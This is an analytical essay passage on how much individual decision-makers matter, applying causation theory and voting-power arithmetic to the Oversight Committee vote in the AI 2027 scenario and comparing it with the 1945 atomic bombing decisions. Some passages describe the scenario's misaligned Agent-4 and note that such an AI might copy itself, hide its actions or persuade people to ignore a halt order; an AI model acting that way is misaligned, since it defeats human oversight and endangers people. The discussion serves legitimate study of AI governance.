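If a crisis lasted only weeks inside one company, a few insiders would make the last decision, but the outcome might not depend on them. A person or body has proximate pivotality if its act immediately settles an outcome, as a sixth vote can settle a committee's decision. Its counterfactual pivotality is how much the final outcome would have differed if it had acted otherwise. The members of OpenBrain's Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* clearly have proximate pivotality. People who favour structural accounts doubt that they have much counterfactual pivotality, because DeepCent would still be two months behind OpenBrain regardless of what the committee did.

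### Assassins and fires

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) uses a story about two assassins to explain the main difficulty with this idea. Both aim at a dictator. The first shoots him dead, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. She killed the dictator, yet he would have died even if she had not fired. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In overdetermination, both assassins shoot, their bullets strike at once, and either bullet would have killed him.

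Lewis dealt with pre-emption by looking at the steps between cause and effect. Once the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on that bullet, and the bullet depends on the woman who fired it. She is a cause of the death even though she made almost no difference to whether the dictator died that day. If OpenBrain built a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone, it would have caused those deaths in the same way, even though DeepCent might have done the same if OpenBrain hadn't.

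*Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, discusses two fires moving towards a house. Fire A burns the house down shortly before fire B would have, so stopping A alone would not have saved it. But if firefighters would have arrived after fire A and before fire B, stopping A would have saved the house. Likewise, delaying OpenBrain by two months could save everyone, but only if somebody uses the time.

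Halpern and Pearl also insist that causal claims are always relative to a model. The modeller decides which events could have gone differently and which are background, and two very similar models can yield different causes. A scenario writer makes the same choice. In *AI 2027* the committee's vote can go either way while the race with China is part of the background, so the vote counts as the cause. A writer who fixed the vote and let China's General Secretary decide whether to race could make him the cause, using much the same facts. Researchers have kept revising Halpern and Pearl's definition, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes, but a better definition wouldn't settle which events a writer should hold fixed.

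### Responsibility for a 6–4 vote

Voting is a common case of overdetermination. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody elected him. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each voter a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive. In an 11–0 win, five others would have to change, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1.

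Surprisingly, the same rule gives each member of the majority in *AI 2027* less responsibility for racing than for slowing down. The scenario doesn't say what happens if the committee ties, so suppose that it needs six votes to slow down and otherwise keeps using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, each of the six who vote to slow down has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have blocked the decision. In the race ending, no single vote is decisive, because one change of mind would produce a 5–5 tie and Agent-4 would stay in use. Another member would have to change first, so each of the six has a responsibility of only 1/2.

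Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what people knew when they acted. In their example, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and none of the ten knows who. That marksman alone is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Committee members similarly don't know before they vote whether their own vote will be decisive, but they can estimate the odds.

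### The odds of casting the deciding vote

Suppose that the ten members vote independently and that each is as likely to vote for slowing down as against it. One member's vote is decisive when exactly five of the other nine vote to slow down. This happens in 126 of the 512 ways nine people can vote, so the chance is about 25%.

Political scientists call this the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power. It assumes that votes don't influence one another and that each voter is equally likely to choose either side (*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, 2022). *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) puts a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election at about 1 in 10 million in the states where one vote mattered most. A member of this imaginary committee is about two and a half million times as likely to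 cast the deciding vote, which gives a writer looking for a consequential choice a clear reason to write about the committee.

The result is different when the question is what would make the committee slow down. Suppose its members are reluctant, each with only a 40% chance of voting to slow down. The proposal then passes about 17% of the time. If public pressure raises every member's chance to 60%, it passes about 63% of the time. If instead one member becomes certain to vote for it and the other nine stay at 40%, it passes only about 27% of the time.

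This comparison favours public pressure partly because of how it is set up. Moving ten people by 20 percentage points adds two votes on average, while making one member certain adds only 0.6 of a vote. Making two members certain would raise the chance to 41%, three to 58% and four to 77%, so the pressure has more effect than converting three members but less than converting four. The calculation doesn't show whether a protest movement can shift the whole committee more easily than a colleague can convert three of its members, which depends on the politics.

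Members can also influence how the others vote. If the member who is certain to vote for slowing down also raises the other nine's chance of doing so from 40% to 50%, the slowdown passes half the time. If that member is instead a chief executive who is certain to vote against it and lowers the others' chance to 30%, it passes only 2.5% of the time. The difference between those two results, due to one person's attitude, is larger than the effect of the public pressure. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an extreme case, an observer who can't vote but is likely to convince the committee. The observer is obviously influential but never pivotal in the technical sense. The strongest arithmetical case for writing about an individual therefore rests on persuasion, and *AI 2027* does show its chief executive persuading the committee.

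### What slowing one company is worth

Someone who changes the committee's vote may still not change the final outcome. Gelman, Silver and Edlin multiplied the chance that a state would be necessary to win the election by the chance that its vote would be tied. For the committee, the same method multiplies how much a person changes the chance of slowing down by how much slowing down raises the chance that people keep control.

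Taken literally, the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) make the second factor 100 percentage points, since people survive one ending and almost nobody survives the other. But several more things have to go right after the vote to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and then find a way to train an AI that people can trust. Because DeepCent is closing the gap, the President also has to persuade the rival American companies to merge into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent must not pull ahead before the extra chips take effect.

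If each of those four steps had a 70% chance of following from the last, all four would happen only about 24% of the time. The other path might turn out well too, because the evidence against Agent-4 is only circumstantial. If that chance were 10%, the vote would raise the probability of a good outcome by 14 percentage points instead of 100.

The table multiplies the two factors. The last three columns give the change in the chance that people keep control, in percentage points.

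| What changes | Change in the chance of slowing down | If slowing down is worth 10 points | If it is worth 50 points | If it is worth 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member votes to slow down, not to continue; the others are at 50% | +25 | 2.5 | 12 | 22 |
| One member goes from 40% to certain; the others stay at 40% | +10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| That member also raises the others to 50% | +33 | 3 | 17 | 30 |
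| Public pressure raises everyone from 40% to 60% | +47 | 5 | 23 | 42 |

The first column of results is the one structural accounts predict, with even the persuasive member adding only three percentage points. But someone with a small effect can still be important, because raising the chance that eight billion people survive by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average.

Formal models give reason to expect the second factor to be low when one company slows down alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country that halts while a rival six months behind carries on. The rival needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. OpenBrain's two-month lead would presumably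 disappear sooner.

A slowdown can even do harm. In Gan's model, two rules that reduce the leading country's risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. In that case the second factor would be negative, and a member who cast the deciding vote for caution would have made things worse. Gan took several of the model's inputs from an AI Futures Project example and presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

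Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), considers three companies racing inside one country. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% if a common rule sets their pace. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. *AI 2027* has no such rule before the branch point, but the merger has a similar effect afterwards.

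This suggests that the President matters more in the slowdown ending than any committee member. Suppose that slowing down is worth 60 points if the merger follows and 10 if it doesn't, and that the President is equally likely to arrange the merger or not. Slowing down is then worth 35 points on average, so a committee member's vote, with a 25% chance of being decisive, is worth about 9. The President's choice is worth 50 once the committee has voted to slow down, and still about 19 after accounting for the 62% chance that an evenly divided committee never does. *AI 2027* branches at the vote but not at the merger.

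One company's restraint may also fail to prevent a disaster, because another company could cause it anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. If each of five companies had an independent 80% chance of holding back a dangerous system, all five would hold back only 33% of the time. Making one of them certain to hold back would raise that to 41%.

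### When members don't vote independently

All these probabilities are invented, and the assumption that members vote independently is certainly wrong, because they hear the same briefings and fear the same rival. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the model of independent, evenly divided voters against American and European elections and rejected it. Elections have far more than ten voters, so we can infer little from their result about how wrong the model is for a committee, but examples show that the error could be large in either direction.

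Suppose the safety team's evidence is equally likely to look convincing or weak. If it looks convincing, each member has a 90% chance of voting to slow down, and if it looks weak, 10%. Before anyone sees the evidence, each member still has a 50% chance of voting to slow down, but the chance that one vote is decisive falls from 25% to 0.4%. The outcome depends almost entirely on how the evidence looks, because members mostly vote in line with it.

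Blocs have the opposite effect. Suppose that four of the ten members are officials who always vote as the President tells them, while the other six vote independently and are each equally likely to vote either way. The President, who has no seat on the committee at this point in the story, decides the result 87.5% of the time. Each independent member decides it about 9% of the time.

A seat or a share of the votes can therefore be a poor guide to power. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives the example of four voters whose votes count 12, 9, 6 and 2. The fourth never affects a majority decision, and the first three are equally powerful because any two of them form a majority.

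### Why the decider may still matter

A defender of *AI 2027* can accept this arithmetic and reply that public pressure can't shelve Agent-4 by itself, because it has to work through the people who can give the order. Lewis later extended his theory to events that involve chance, so that one event can cause another by making it much more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, where turning up a dial makes an explosion more probable but not certain. Pressure that raises the chance of slowing down from 17% to 63% is a cause in this sense, even though the committee might have slowed down anyway. The protesters and the six committee members then belong to one chain of causes, and a scene set in the committee room shows the pressure taking effect.

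The second reply concerns replaceability. A decision-maker is replaceable if the most likely stand-in would have done the same thing. Swapping one committee member who has a 40% chance of voting to slow down for another with the same chance doesn't change the odds of a slowdown. Company heads may also be replaceable over ten years. But if the committee votes within weeks, there is little time to replace a member, so whoever has the seat that month casts the vote. DeepCent is also a poor substitute for OpenBrain during the two months when only OpenBrain has an Agent-4.

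Rivals don't always press on, either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that must each decide whether to slow down when the other might not. When the companies are level, both pause if their AI is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and both race if it is. One company's caution therefore makes more difference early on. Agent-4, which OpenBrain's researchers can no longer reliably check, looks more like the case where both race, though OpenBrain and DeepCent aren't level when the committee votes.

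How much a member matters also depends on how evenly the committee is divided. If each of the other nine has a 50% chance of voting to slow down, the tenth member's vote is decisive 25% of the time. At 30% it is decisive 7% of the time, and at 10% less than once in a thousand votes. A crisis could produce an even split by setting a strong fear of AI against a strong fear of China, and *AI 2027* depicts such a crisis.

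Wargames offer less encouraging evidence, since no team in the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* delayed its most advanced AI over safety. If real executives and officials behave like those players, a 6–4 vote is very unlikely and a single member would hardly ever change the outcome. Organisers could test this by having many groups of executives and officials hold the same vote on Agent-4, varying only the strength of the evidence or the size of China's lag.

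### How a scenario could show both

A writer could keep the vote and add endings that show how much depends on it. In the most useful one, the committee would slow down, the President would fail to merge the companies, and DeepCent would win the race with its own misaligned system. In another, the committee could continue and OpenBrain could catch Agent-4 a month later. Readers would then see that the vote changes the odds but doesn't determine the outcome.

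The scenario should also branch on whether the whistleblower leaks the memo. If the leak raises every member's chance of voting to slow down from 40% to 60%, it adds 47 points to the chance of slowing down, more than any single vote could. If there was an even chance that another employee would have leaked the memo instead, the whistleblower's own contribution falls to about 23 points. In *AI 2027* the leak happens in both endings and is described in a single sentence, so readers can't tell whether it mattered.

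A story can easily show that a decision-maker is replaceable. A chief executive could resign in August and a successor could make the same decisions in September. If the writers believe the successor would decide differently, they would have to explain why. *AI 2027* already puts a small chart of the state of the world beside each chapter. A chart beside each major decision could give the writers' estimate of how the odds would have changed if a likely stand-in had made it.

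## The atomic bombing of Japan as a test case

Nobody can test whether a different committee would have changed OpenBrain's vote, but historians can study a real decision about a new technology. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and most people still credit or blame President Harry Truman for the decision. The records of the programme that built the bomb would fill more than three and a half kilometres of shelves, so scholars can trace who decided what, and when, in unusual detail.

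### The popular account

In the popular account, Truman had two terrible options in the summer of 1945. He could invade Japan, whose soldiers had just shown on Okinawa how fiercely they would still fight, or he could use a new weapon that might shock Japan's rulers into surrendering. He weighed how many people each would kill and chose the bomb.

Henry Stimson, Secretary of War under Roosevelt and Truman, published the classic version in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947. In *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, the historian Sean Malloy (2007) points out that Stimson was only nominally its author, because McGeorge Bundy assembled the article from drafts by people who had worked on the bomb. Truman told a similar story in his memoirs in 1955. In a speech for a dinner of Washington journalists in December 1945, he had written that he and Stimson weighed the question "most prayerfully", but "the President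 had to decide". The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces the speech for *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

American leaders did fear the casualties an invasion of Japan would bring. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 magazine article by Knebel and Bailey based on newly declassified files, reports that at a White House meeting on 18 June 1945, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, expected 31,000 casualties in the first month. Admiral William Leahy thought casualties might reach 35% of the invasion force of 766,000, or about 268,000. Stimson feared as many as a million.

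Truman never had to choose between the bomb and an invasion. In *Four Days in May*, Malloy (2009) found no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use the bomb. Officials argued about where, when and how to use it. On 6 June, before Truman had approved the invasion plan, Stimson gave him a committee's recommendations for using the bomb. Preparations for the bombing and the invasion then went ahead together.

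### What Roosevelt's programme had already settled

President Franklin Roosevelt began the all-out effort to build the bomb in 1942 and gave the construction work to the Army. The Army put Leslie Groves in charge, an engineer who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon. According to *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (Anders 1988), Roosevelt nominally headed the project's top policy group but never took part in its proceedings. Groves gradually took over decisions that the committees might have made. He kept a tiny headquarters and relied on spoken instructions, so formal decisions are hard to find even in the project's many records.

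Congress had little say. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled that congressional leaders hid the project's money inside other budget items and told their colleagues not to ask about it. On 30 December 1944 Roosevelt spent a little over half an hour with Stimson and Groves and approved two progress reports. One was almost five months old, and work had gone ahead before he approved it.

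In a 1970 interview quoted in the Marshall Foundation's *The Manhattan Project* (2023), Groves said that the idea of using the bomb during the war dated back to when Roosevelt first heard about the weapon. But in September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed only that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration".

Meanwhile, engineers were narrowing the choice of targets. In May 1943 a committee of scientists and officers had preferred to attack a Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. They chose Japan over Germany because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode, and they chose a harbour because a dud would sink in deep water. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, therefore worked on versions that would explode underwater as well as in the air.

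In December 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, worried that it was pursuing too many designs. He asked William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of turning the physics into a weapon, to postpone the underwater ones, which needed more work and might not sink many ships. Parsons resisted, then gave way. Malloy found no sign that they consulted senior officials in Washington.

The design they kept was suited to cities. A bomb that explodes high in the air flattens houses and light factories over a wide area but does little harm to bunkers or warships. The aircraft had to fly at about 30,000 feet to escape the blast, and from that height a crew could reliably hit only a large target. Japanese cities were easy to find and full of lightly built houses. Malloy concludes that the assumption of a city target took hold in 1943–44, before the March 1945 firebombing of Tokyo that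 other historians have used to explain it.

This is good evidence that choices made well below the president shaped what he could do, although Malloy admits that the records are fragmentary. The Los Alamos design still left more than one option, because the bomb could have destroyed an evacuated factory district as well as a crowded one. On 29 May 1945 Marshall suggested attacking a naval installation first and then, if necessary, choosing several manufacturing areas and warning the people there to leave.

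### The committees of May 1945

The Target Committee brought Los Alamos scientists together with Army Air Forces officers. At its first meeting, on 27 April, it decided to look for large urban areas at least three miles across. On 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The most important war factories in all three were on the outskirts, so the committee recommended ignoring them and aiming at the centre of each city.

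Two days later Stimson called Groves to his office and demanded to see the list. Groves tried to put him off, saying Marshall should see it first. By Groves's later account, Stimson answered, "On this matter I am the kingpin." He rejected Kyoto, which he had visited in the 1920s and regarded as Japan's cultural capital. Malloy thinks Stimson and Marshall probably objected to more than Kyoto, because Groves wrote that day that they had not approved "the three targets".

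The Interim Committee met on 31 May. Truman had authorised it to advise on postwar atomic energy, but its members also discussed how to use the bomb. They talked about a harmless demonstration only over lunch, where Oppenheimer and Groves argued that nothing would impress Japan except an attack on real buildings. In the afternoon the members agreed to give no warning. Stimson insisted that they couldn't concentrate on a civilian area. James Conant, the president of Harvard, proposed as the target "a vital war plant employing a large number of workers", closely surrounded by workers' houses, and Stimson accepted.

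Groves knew that the Target Committee had already decided against aiming at war plants, but there is no evidence that he told the others. Marshall, the strongest supporter of a military target, had left at lunchtime. Even the historian Robert Newman, who defends the bombing, concedes that the meeting might have ended differently if Marshall had stayed.

A scenario writer could reasonably choose that afternoon's meeting as a branch point in 1945. Like OpenBrain's committee, a handful of officials and experts met in one room with incomplete information, and one person's presence might have changed the result. But they were discussing which part of Japan to bomb, so a different result would probably have meant a different first target, not a decision against using the bomb.

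### Truman's hundred days

Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Groves believed Truman had known nothing about the project until then. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April, 103 days before the attack on Hiroshima, and it lasted about 45 minutes. Groves had prepared a report of more than 20 pages, and he recalled that Truman kept interrupting his reading to complain, "I don't like to read papers."

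Groves later described Truman's part in the decision as "one of noninterference", meaning that the president chose not to upset the existing plans. In a livelier and now famous version of this view, Truman was "like a little boy on a toboggan". Knebel and Bailey brought the phrase to a wide audience, attributing it to a "recent statement" by Groves without saying where he had made it. They also reported his explanation that Truman never had an opportunity to say yes and could only have said no. Groves still believed the president had power, and said in an interview at about the same time that only Truman could make the decision and that a refusal would have ended the matter.

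Truman also heard little from people who might have encouraged him to refuse. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to begin atomic research, led the scientists who opposed an attack without warning. They addressed petitions to the president, and a senior officer under Groves urged Groves to pass them on, but Knebel and Bailey found that Truman never received them. He saw a few other objections, including one from Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who wanted to warn Japan.

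The nearest thing to a presidential order was a directive of 25 July. Groves drafted it, Stimson and Marshall approved it from the Potsdam conference in Germany, and the acting chief of staff, Thomas Handy, sent it to the air commander in the Pacific, Carl Spaatz. It authorised an attack on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and the use of more bombs as they became ready, without further permission. Truman almost certainly discussed the directive at Potsdam, but he never signed it.

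Officers in the Pacific made many of the remaining choices. They dropped Niigata from the list because its layout wouldn't show the blast's effects well, and they chose their own aiming points. On 31 July Spaatz warned Washington that every target except Hiroshima seemed to have an Allied prisoner-of-war camp nearby. Without asking Stimson, Groves told Spaatz to continue.

The first bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima on 6 August and killed about 80,000 people at once. Three days later, cloud and smoke hid Kokura from the second crew, so they flew on to Nagasaki, though nobody in Washington had specifically decided to bomb it that day. The second bomb killed about 35,000 more people. Many others died later of injuries and radiation sickness.

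### Historians who disagree about Truman's choice

Some historians still hold that Truman made the decision himself. In his 1992 biography *Truman*, David McCullough treated a note the president wrote at the end of July as the decision. The note gave permission to release something when ready but not before 2 August, and McCullough called this "the decision only he could make". According to an article on the history website Not Even Past, Truman was approving the release of a press statement.

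The case for a presidential decision doesn't depend on that note. Truman knew the bomb was coming and wrote in his diary on 25 July that it would be used against Japan by 10 August. He also made a diplomatic choice that might have affected whether it was used at all. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged him to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor. Truman said he was thinking along the same lines and sent Grew to consult Stimson and the military chiefs, who put the question off. At Potsdam in July, Stimson proposed making the offer before using the bomb. Truman and his new secretary of state, James Byrnes, refused.

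Nobody knows whether Japan would have accepted, but Truman had an alternative and turned it down. Critics such as Gar Alperovitz also treat the bombing as a choice, though they think Truman's main motive was to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. These critics and Truman's defenders disagree about his motives, but both give him a larger role in the bombing than Groves did.

Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, argued from the 1970s onwards that Truman had inherited Roosevelt's assumption that the United States would use the bomb and had no strong reason to question it. In Bernstein's view, using it might also save American lives, end the war before Soviet troops gained much in Asia, and justify the project's enormous cost. None of these motives had to be decisive, because the bomb would be used unless Truman found a reason to stop.

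Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood the only major decision he did make. When Stimson asked him in July to keep Kyoto off the target list, Stimson exaggerated how much Kyoto differed from Hiroshima. Truman agreed, believing he was choosing a military base instead of a city. His diary for 25 July fits this reading, since he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children.

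Malloy reads the same entry as partly "self-deception", which the target reports made easier by stressing the cities' war industries. Truman could have sensed the truth and preferred not to ask. These two states of mind are hard to tell apart because this entry is the only evidence from before Hiroshima that Truman had moral worries about using the bomb.

Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, adds that Truman learned on 8 August what Hiroshima really was and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. The claim about Nagasaki has some support. On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram listing one bomb for about 6 August and another for about 24 August. The list covered only plutonium bombs, the type tested in New Mexico, and left out the untested uranium bomb, so Truman could easily have expected a single attack early in the month.

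One difficulty for the claim about Hiroshima is that Truman told the public on 9 August that the city was "a military base". If he had learned otherwise the day before, he either said something he no longer believed or failed to correct a text written earlier.

Wellerstein's book won the Truman Library Institute's 2026 book award. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Eric Ross calls the book's argument about the bombing its most original and provocative part. He finds the chapters on 1945–50 brisker and thinks Wellerstein should have done more to trace Truman's influence on later presidents. Wellerstein and Malloy differ less than they seem to on who directed the bombing, because Truman did not change the plan, whether he was misled or misled himself.

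### Three ways to explain the same event

The political scientist Graham Allison offered a way to compare these accounts in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis with three different models. His rational actor model treats a government as one person who picks the best means to an end. In the organisational process model, a government's actions are the output of large organisations following their own routines, which leaders can start, stop or disturb but can't redesign overnight. The third model explains the government's actions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and skills, which may produce an outcome that none of them wanted.

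| Model | What it explains about the bombing | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Why using the bomb seemed obvious to leaders who wanted a quick victory, fewer American deaths and a stronger position against the Soviet Union | Why officials planned the attacks before agreeing on acceptable surrender terms; why crews aimed at city centres, not war plants |
| Organisational process | The choice of cities, the crews' freedom to pick aiming points, and the attack on Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima | Why Kyoto escaped; why the attacks stopped when another bomb was nearly ready |
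| Bargaining among officials | Stimson's rescue of Kyoto, Conant's compromise, and the petitions that never reached Truman | Why use of the bomb never became a subject of bargaining in the first place |

The rational actor model is closest to the popular account, and it has some merit. Two attacks in quick succession could have convinced Japan that the United States had many bombs, and Groves had thought for some time that two would be enough to end the war. But there is no record of Truman reasoning this way about Nagasaki. The crew attacked that day because the bomb was ready, bad weather was forecast for the following days and their orders already authorised the attack.

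The sparing of Kyoto is the best evidence for bargaining. Groves repeatedly asked Stimson to reconsider, and even sent a request to Potsdam, but Stimson refused and won Truman's support. One official's rank and knowledge of the city probably saved a great many of its million or so inhabitants. Once Groves had given up on Kyoto, he added Nagasaki to the target list, and its people were bombed instead.

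The models work best together. Roosevelt's government had goals that made the bomb attractive, engineers and officers turned those goals into a plan for destroying cities, and a few officials bargained over the details. Truman's refusal to offer Japan better terms fits any of the three, because it was a president's choice, his advisers disagreed about it, and the timetable for the bomb was already under way.

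### What changed on 10 August

On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next bomb would be ready to use within about a week. A handwritten note at the bottom, signed by Marshall, orders that the bomb not be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic attacks to stop. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and didn't like killing "all those kids".

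Under the July directive, the attacks would continue unless somebody stopped them. The order reversed this default, so that after 10 August they would stop unless the president ordered another. Truman would now have to make the kind of decision that the popular account assumes he had already made. The change helps to explain why one person can matter much more in one week than in the week before. Truman had the same legal authority throughout, but further attacks did not depend on his using it until the rule changed.

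The halt may not have saved any lives, because Japan surrendered on 14 August, before the third bomb could have been ready. A British diplomat reported that Truman had said earlier that day that he might have no alternative but to bomb Tokyo. The halt is therefore evidence that Truman could take control of the weapon, but much weaker evidence of how he would have used that control if the war had gone on.

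Truman's later conduct is stronger evidence that the person in office made a difference, because he acted against steady pressure for years. Military leaders wanted custody of the atomic bombs, and he mostly kept them under civilian control. When they pressed him during the Berlin airlift in July 1948, he told them that "this isn't a military weapon". During the Korean War he did transfer a small number to the armed forces. Ross reports Wellerstein's argument that the transfer was part of an unspoken bargain, in which Truman showed support for the military while dismissing General Douglas MacArthur. But Truman kept the power to order their use and never exercised it.

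Wellerstein thinks these choices helped establish the custom of not using nuclear weapons, and that Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the century. A different president might well have handed the bombs over sooner. But Truman couldn't control everything, and he approved the much more powerful hydrogen bomb partly because of anti-communist pressure at home.

Wallace, who was in the cabinet, had been Roosevelt's vice president until January 1945 and belonged to the project's top policy group. If Roosevelt had kept him as vice president, Wallace would have become president having known about the bomb for years. He might have asked harder questions or been more committed to the plan. Either way, the difference would have come as much from what he had learned before taking office as from his character.

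### A small group all the same

A small group made most of the decisions behind the bombing. By Groves's count, the project employed nearly 150,000 people at its peak, and his rule was that each should know only what the job required. The Target Committee, the Interim Committee and its panel of scientists had about two dozen members between them. Groves, Marshall, Parsons and a few others made many of the remaining decisions.

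The case therefore does more to weaken the idea that presidents make the decisive choices than the idea that insiders do. Hughes's concept of technological momentum explains why the work continued after Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for it. But Oppenheimer abandoned the underwater bomb, Stimson took Kyoto off the target list and Groves decided what the others were told. Someone else in any of these jobs could have chosen differently.

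The elite behind the atomic bombing looks different from the one in *AI 2027*. Its members rarely faced a clear question and never held a close vote on the main one. They made their most important choices in separate meetings over two years, often in response to technical problems. A scenario modelled on the events of 1943–45 would spend more time on the engineers who chose what to build and the people who wrote the memos that leaders read, and less on the final meeting.

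### Where the comparison with AI companies weakens

Truman commanded the people who held the bomb. If he had decided against using it, Groves would have obeyed. An American president has no such direct authority over private companies, and stopping one would leave its rivals at work. The President in *AI 2027* therefore has to merge companies before he can control much.

By the summer of 1945 the United States had no competitor in building an atomic bomb. Germany had surrendered, and Japan was far from having one. Truman could have waited a month without another country overtaking the United States, although American soldiers would have kept dying. OpenBrain's committee can't wait as safely, because DeepCent is two months behind. The bombing shows that a project can continue without a race, but it gives no direct evidence about how leaders behave during one.

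A bomb also stays where its owners put it, so Truman could be confident that his order on 10 August would work. An AI like Agent-4 might copy itself, hide its actions or persuade people to ignore such an order. Agent-4 is already doing AI research before the committee votes, so no single event, like the release of a bomb, shows everyone that its use has begun.

Finally, the Manhattan Project was exceptional. Congress funded it without knowing what it was for, and wartime secrecy kept nearly everyone else out. AI companies sell their products to hundreds of millions of people, and journalists, investors and state officials watch them closely, even if much of what they do internally is still hidden. Aschenbrenner took the Manhattan Project as his model for the government's role in AI. A writer who uses that model starts with a few decision-makers, while one who used the history of the electricity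 industry would probably start with many more.
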